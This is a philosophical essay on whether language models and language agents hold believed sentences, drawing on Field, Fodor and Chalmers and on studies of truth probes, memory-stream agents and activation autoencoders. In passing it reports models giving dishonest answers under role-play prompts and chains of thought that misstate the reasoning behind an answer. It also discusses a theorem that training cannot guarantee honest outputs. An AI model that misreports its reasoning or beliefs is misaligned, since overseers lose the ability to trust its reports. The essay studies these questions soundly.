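In an earlier paper, *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Glock held that we can ascribe only simple thoughts to animals, and that even then the words we use have connections that go beyond what they describe. If we say that a dog believes the cat is in the tree, someone can ask whether it also believes that the cat is in a plant, or that the cat will still be there on Thursday. These questions may have no good answers, even if the original report was true. Similar questions about an infant who looks under the bed for her ball may also have no good answers at first, but two years later she can answer most of them.

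## What would count as a believed sentence in an AI system?

The dog appeared to have something like a belief that was hard to put into words, and nobody could ask it whether it thought the cat was in a plant. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will answer that question in fluent English, but it is difficult to find out whether the model believes* any of the sentences it produces.

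At least three things in an AI system might be the sentence that Field's formula requires. The most obvious is the text a model outputs. Another is the text that some programs built around a model store and later retrieve. A third is the numerical activity inside a model as it processes text, which doesn't look like a sentence but might work as one.

### The words that come out

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose someone asks about rivers and the model outputs, token by token, "The Danube is longer than the Rhine."

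The meaning half of Field's formula raises few problems here, since an English-speaking reporter doesn't have to translate. Even on a causal theory of reference, "Danube" plausibly refers to the river when a model produces it, because the model got the word from texts by people in the same chain of speakers as the teacher who taught it to Lena. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the natural language they use.

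A sentence that a model outputs may not be one it believes*. A believed* sentence combines with others to produce new ones and helps determine what the believer does, whereas an output sentence has already been produced and may have no further effects. An actor can likewise say "I am the Prince of Denmark" every night without believing* it.

A language model may write a sentence without believing it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and knows about an incident there. The president arrives and asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which contradicted the prompt, but it also described the guard's posture and gaze, as a novelist might. MASK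 would count the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model "believes" it is in this situation.

Gemini responded differently when the researchers told it that it was Qwen, another AI model. It kept answering as Qwen and was hard to talk out of it, so they suggest that the prompt really changed its beliefs about its own identity. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. "I am Qwen" and "All documents are secure" are both false sentences in plain English. If only one of them expresses a belief, the difference lies in how the model responds to further prompts and can't be found by reading the sentences.

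Reliable output wouldn't be enough either. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. The table could supply the sentence about the Danube in all the right conversations, but it would look up each reply separately and never combine one sentence with another. Real language models don't work like this, but the example shows that English output doesn't guarantee that a system believes* anything. And if a system does believe something, its output doesn't show that the belief is in English, since Angus could say "yes" to a question about Edinburgh by consulting a map.

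Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a method called chain of thought, and these steps can affect what they write next. If a model writes "Today is Monday" and then "So the museum is closed", it computes the second sentence from text that includes the first. An experimenter can apply Field's test of covering up a premise by deleting the first sentence and checking whether the conclusion still appears. Chalmers points out that these chains are already in propositional form, so they would be a convenient record of the model's reasoning if they were accurate. But he cites experiments from 2023 in which models often gave false accounts of why they had reached an answer, and he expects the chains to leave out a good deal. When a model reaches its answer some other way, the written steps don't play the role of beliefs, even if they look sensible.

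Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training a model with feedback based only on its behaviour can't guarantee that its output will always match its beliefs. In their example, a system learns to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers reward correct answers, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check answers about it directly. An honest system would give its own best guess about the sunshine, while another might give whatever answer the developers would accept as true. Both can earn full reward in training. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so honest systems may still be common in practice. It represents a system's beliefs as a causal model of the weather and doesn't require any of them to be sentences.

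### Sentences in a memory file

Text has a larger role in a language agent, a program that combines a language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that, on most theories of belief and desire, such agents have both. Its main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town.

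An agent in Smallville starts with a written backstory. As it moves around, the program adds English sentences about its surroundings to a file called the memory stream. The file soon grows long, so the program has the model (GPT-3.5) score the memories for importance and pick out those relevant to the present situation. The model also draws general conclusions from the memories and writes a plan for each day, which goes into the same file. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them all and asked what they would like to do at the party.

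Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply three conditions from Fodor. A psychological theory implies that a system has beliefs and desires if, under the theory, the system has states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and mostly conform to commonsense generalizations about belief and desire. The sentences in the memory stream seem to meet all three conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English!"

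These sentences are much better candidates for believed sentences than a chatbot's output. An experimenter can open the file and read them. She can also delete the sentence about the party before the agent makes its plan, and the agent will presumably then spend the day differently. The agents of 2023 ran on a model that is very weak by today's standards, but the argument depends on how the parts fit together, not on how capable the model is.

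A sentence stored in a file affects what the agent does only if the model uses it. Suppose the memory stream contains "The café closes at six" and "It is seven o'clock." The agent will stay away from the café only if the model picks out these two sentences, works out that the café is closed, and writes a suitable plan. Between reading the sentences and writing the plan, the model goes through states that are long lists of numbers, so what looks like reasoning in English may involve repeatedly converting English into numbers and back.

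A defender of the argument can reply that this is also true of Field's inference device, which scanned a person's inner sentences and added others. The device itself did not have to consist of sentences, and sentences in a human brain also need some machinery to act on them. This is a good reply, and it would be complete if the model only applied rules to the form of the stored sentences.

The model also contributes information that isn't in the file. The memory stream needn't include the sentence "People can't come to a party they haven't heard about", yet the agent still invites people. Field counted the obvious consequences of stored sentences as believed, but this one doesn't follow from anything stored. The model learned it in training. If the agent believes it, at least one of its beliefs has no English sentence in the file, and the stored sentences would be of little use without many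 more beliefs like it.

The model also affects what the stored sentences mean. Otto's screen showed "It's raining" whenever it snowed, and we had to say that he believed it was snowing. Suppose we replace the model in the party-planning agent with one that learned from texts in which "party" and "funeral" were swapped. The file would be the same, letter for letter, but the agent would now ask its guests to wear black. By Field's standards of translation, the stored word "party" would translate as our "funeral". So a stored sentence is English only if it is connected in the right way with the states of a model that reads it.

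Whether a sentence counts as a desire also depends on how the program uses it. In Smallville, according to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence such as "You desire that there is a party" in the same file as everything else. The sentence works as a desire because the program passes it to the model when it is time to plan. The word "desire" wouldn't be enough by itself, since a person can believe that she wants to learn Latin and never open a grammar book.

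It is also unclear who has these beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that a puppet could behave exactly as a believer would and still have no beliefs, because any explanation of its behaviour involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that behaviour. They suggest this as a reason for denying beliefs to companies and to characters in novels. The same could apply to the agents in Smallville if the model has thoughts about their behaviour, since a program gives the model a person's backstory and memories and has it write what that person will do next.

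Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons to deny that the agent is a puppet of the model. They compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, and people are not puppets of their own cortex. They also doubt that a model without the surrounding program has stable enough desires to count as an agent. Both reasons are reasonable, but if the model is like a cortex, most of the agent's thinking happens in the model. We therefore have to look at the model's internal states to find out whether that thinking uses sentences.

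### Reading truth off the activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it has a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some piece of information from the positions of these points.

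Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used probes to separate true statements from false ones. At each layer, they went through the following steps:

1. They gave the model many statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label saying whether it was true.
2. They recorded the activation at the final full stop, where the model has information from the whole statement.
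3. They subtracted the average activation of the training statements, which left a centred list *h*.
4. They looked for a list of weights *w* that would make the total *w · h* high for true statements and low for false ones. (To get this total, one multiplies each number in *h* by its weight and adds up the results.) The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turned the total into a probability that the statement was true.
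5. They tested the weights on statements that they had kept back.

The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

The study covered four models and nine kinds of statement. Six kinds were about cities and countries, ranging from single facts, negations and pairs of facts to counting tasks such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. The other three were equations with one, two or three operations. A probe's score reflected how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe always ranked the false statement higher.

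In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple facts was nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10. This could happen if the early layers register only whether a city and a country go together. A probe trained only on statements without "not" would treat that match as truth, so it would count "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Australia" as false.

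The problem disappears in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38 per cent and the second for about 10. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and in later layers the second accounted for more. For arithmetic and real counting, truth became readable only in later layers. Instructing the model to assess whether a statement was correct also changed the directions.

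This helps to explain mixed results in earlier research. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that classifiers could separate true from false statements by a model's internal states, but Levinstein and Herrmann showed a year later that these classifiers failed on negations. Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over from one topic to another. To test whether their probes were just picking up on wording, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the old results with those of a decoder given only the words. In one case, where the training statements were about cities and the test statements were negated claims about Spanish words, the decoder scored 0.50, which is chance, while the probes on two models had scored 0.96 and 0.99. In another, where the training statements said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said "smaller", the probes had scored only 0.07 and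 0.55. So models seem to carry information about whether what they read is true, but a probe that finds it in one setting may miss it in another.

Even a perfect probe would fall far short of identifying a sentence that the model believes*. It gives one number, which is equally high for "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Germany", so someone who saw only the number couldn't tell which city it concerned. The researcher can tell because she supplied the content when she chose the statement, and the probe only labelled it true or false.

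If a model represented a statement internally and marked it as true, and the mark affected what the model did next, the marked representation would be much like a sentence in Fodor's belief-box. But the probe detects only the mark, and Field's argument for inner sentences was about the parts of the representation. The probe doesn't show that the model represents Paris with one element and France with another, or that it uses the same element for Paris when it reads something else about the city.

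It is also unclear whether the mark stands for what the model believes. Poulis and colleagues labelled each statement by whether it was in fact true. If a model were wrong about Dortmund, a probe that agreed with the labels would be right about the city but would misreport the model's belief. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) offers some evidence that a model's knowledge affects how well different probes perform. In the small models it examined, the fewer of the facts a model could produce, the more a full probe outperformed a single direction. Chalmers also points out that researchers must already know which statements are true to train a probe, and that this is much harder in realistic cases than in artificial ones.

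### From truth values to sentences

Chalmers argues that interpretability researchers should aim to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes toward propositions, such as belief and desire. He calls this "propositional interpretability". Finding which concepts are active in a system isn't enough, because a system with active concepts of killing and of humans could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers also distinguishes the information a state carries from how the system uses it, and a probe by itself shows only what information is there.

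By 2024 researchers had some pieces of what Field's account would need. Templeton and colleagues found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The direction is a promising part for an inner sentence because it has the right causes and effects, but it corresponds to a name rather than a whole sentence.

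A year earlier, Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes on its activations to detect, for example, whether a particular square held a black tile. When they altered the activations so that the probe read "white" instead, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. The network's internal state therefore has content that could be true or false, and it guides action. But a record of each square's colour is more like Angus's map than like a sentence, and each square needs its own probe.

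Feng and colleagues (2024) come closest to finding sentences in a model. They trained one probe to find people's names in the activations and another to find countries, and used a third to match the names with the countries. When the model read a text about several people, they could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." This method relies on the parts of a proposition and how they combine. But it found only the kind of proposition the researchers had looked for, so it doesn't show what else the model might have been representing.

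Other work suggests some caution about stored beliefs. A model's lasting information is in its weights, the numbers set during training, while its activations exist only when it is processing something. In 2022 Meng and colleagues altered some of a model's weights so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even included advice to fly there to see it. But when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, the model didn't supply the name "Eiffel Tower". We would expect a person who had stored the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to do both.

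More recent methods produce whole English sentences about activations. Anthropic introduced one, the natural language autoencoder, in 2026. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short English description of it. The other receives only that description and uses it to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the rebuilt activations capture about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation among the originals.

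In one experiment, a model was partway through a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation included an intention to end the next line with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

Šekrst and Geld argue that such a description may identify the activation without translating it. The second copy only needs enough information to identify the activation in order to rebuild it, and a description can provide this while being wrong about what the activation does. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. Rebuilding activations doesn't require readable English. The descriptions are readable because the designers started from summaries written by Claude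 and penalized the system for drifting away from that style.

Other researchers have found more ordinary faults. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions include false claims about the text the model has just read, and that further training doesn't make these less common. *Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains models to answer English questions about activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the current versions hallucinate and give vague answers.

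The functional half of Field's account has a problem too. In another experiment with natural language autoencoders, researchers changed a description in which even numbers earned a reward to one in which they earned a penalty. The model's choices changed accordingly, and the researchers took the description to have revealed its belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might instead be a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give a certain output. The experiment shows that the state helps cause the choice, but a state can cause behavior without being a belief. Whatever makes the piping plover pretend to have a broken wing is an example. To show that the model believes* something about even numbers, researchers would have to find the same state influencing its behavior in other tasks, in combination with other goals.

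Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would keep a running list of a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. He takes the format of its entries from David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined interpreting a man called Karl from a complete physical description. An entry says that Karl believes, to some degree, the proposition expressed by a certain sentence "of our/Karl's language". Like Field's later formula, this format identifies a belief using a sentence, which may be in the reporter's own language.

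The similarity is limited, because Chalmers denies that propositional interpretability requires a language of thought. He extends the idea of an attitude to states that resemble maps, and allows that some contents may be impossible to express in our language or the system's own. An entry in the log could therefore be accurate even if nothing in the model had the structure of the entry's English sentence. The sentence would label the model's state, much as that-clauses labeled beliefs for Loar.

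### One number behind sixteen answers

If the sentences are only labels, we can ask whether the labels are useful without looking inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first domain, the model read the medical details of somebody who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to predict which of two conditions would give the higher result.

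For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 separate responses. One was a numerical probability, for instance that the patient had the disease, and two were judgments of likelihood on a scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of these came with instructions about how cautious to be, in three equivalent forms. For example, the researchers might tell the model to say yes if the probability was above one third, tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer it a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. If the probability is *p*, the bet is worth taking when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above one third.

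The hypothesis was that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. One number could in principle encode any behaviour if there were no limits on how to read it. So Smolin and Wilder required each decision to depend on *z* in a simple way:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and β is positive, so a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's responses to a case and used it to predict the others.

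This worked well for the most capable models. Predicted and actual responses put cases in the same order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. The method worked much less well for the weaker models. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses together. Predictions for these models also remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations to two domains and tested them on the third. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

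The weaker models also responded differently to instructions that should have been equivalent. Many needed a higher *z* to say yes when saying yes meant placing a bet. Smolin and Wilder still think it can be useful to credit such models with degrees of belief, because their responses rise and fall together, though not on the scale of probabilities in the prompt.

These results are good evidence that the stronger models have something with part of the functional role of belief, because whatever *z* stands for affects many kinds of response and combines with different instructions about risk. The results are not evidence about the format of the state, since the proposition that the patient has kidney disease came from the researchers' question and *z* is a number with no parts. A model could pass the test by using inner sentences or by some method nobody has thought of.

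The decisions were also only text, and no patient had a blood test because of them. We often learn what a person believes when she does something that contradicts what she says. Smith and colleagues point out that this evidence isn't available for models that only converse, because they have no clear distinction between acting and speaking. They suggest models that use tools or write software may be better subjects. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they want the method tried on tasks that take more than one step.

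They also found that it isn't obvious what should take the place of X in "X believes that p". They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Two conversations with the same model can therefore lead to different beliefs about the same patient. It may be better to attribute a belief to the model together with the text it has just produced than to the model alone.

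### How exact is a model's belief?

Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in attributing a belief to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. They mention the view that a believer needs an inner sentence but set it aside, partly because their own view is more liberal. On their view, an explicit representation might be enough for belief but wouldn't be necessary.

Like Dennett, they accept that behaviour may not settle exactly what somebody believes. They imagine a woman who gets to the office and says she has left her keycard at home. What she says and does would fit many beliefs, such as that she left it in the bedroom, on a flat surface somewhere, or in her coat pocket, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them she holds.

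We are less certain about what a language model believes than about what an animal believes, because we don't know what the model wants. We can be fairly sure that animals want to eat, mate and avoid danger, and Glock used such needs to narrow down what a dog believes. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to make a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter. It might have believed the letter was right, or it might have wanted to mislead the user. But it often went on to explain that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was trying both to refuse and to follow the instruction to give a single letter. Without the explanation,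 the wrong letter would have fitted all three interpretations equally well.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this point to thought logging. If several sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of a system, there may be no single correct list to log, and the log's contents will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. The paper concludes that we must either find stricter constraints on interpretation or stop treating belief as a matter of interpretation.

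On Field's account, if the woman at the office has stored the sentence "My keycard is at home" and nothing more specific, we can say that she believes just that, and that "It's in the bedroom" is a guess she might make if asked. The same would apply to a language agent with "The keycard is at home" in its memory file. But the agent's sentence gets its meaning from how the model uses it. If "home" sometimes leads the model to plan a trip to the agent's flat and sometimes to its home town, the sentence will have two possible translations, and we won't be able to tell from the file which is right.
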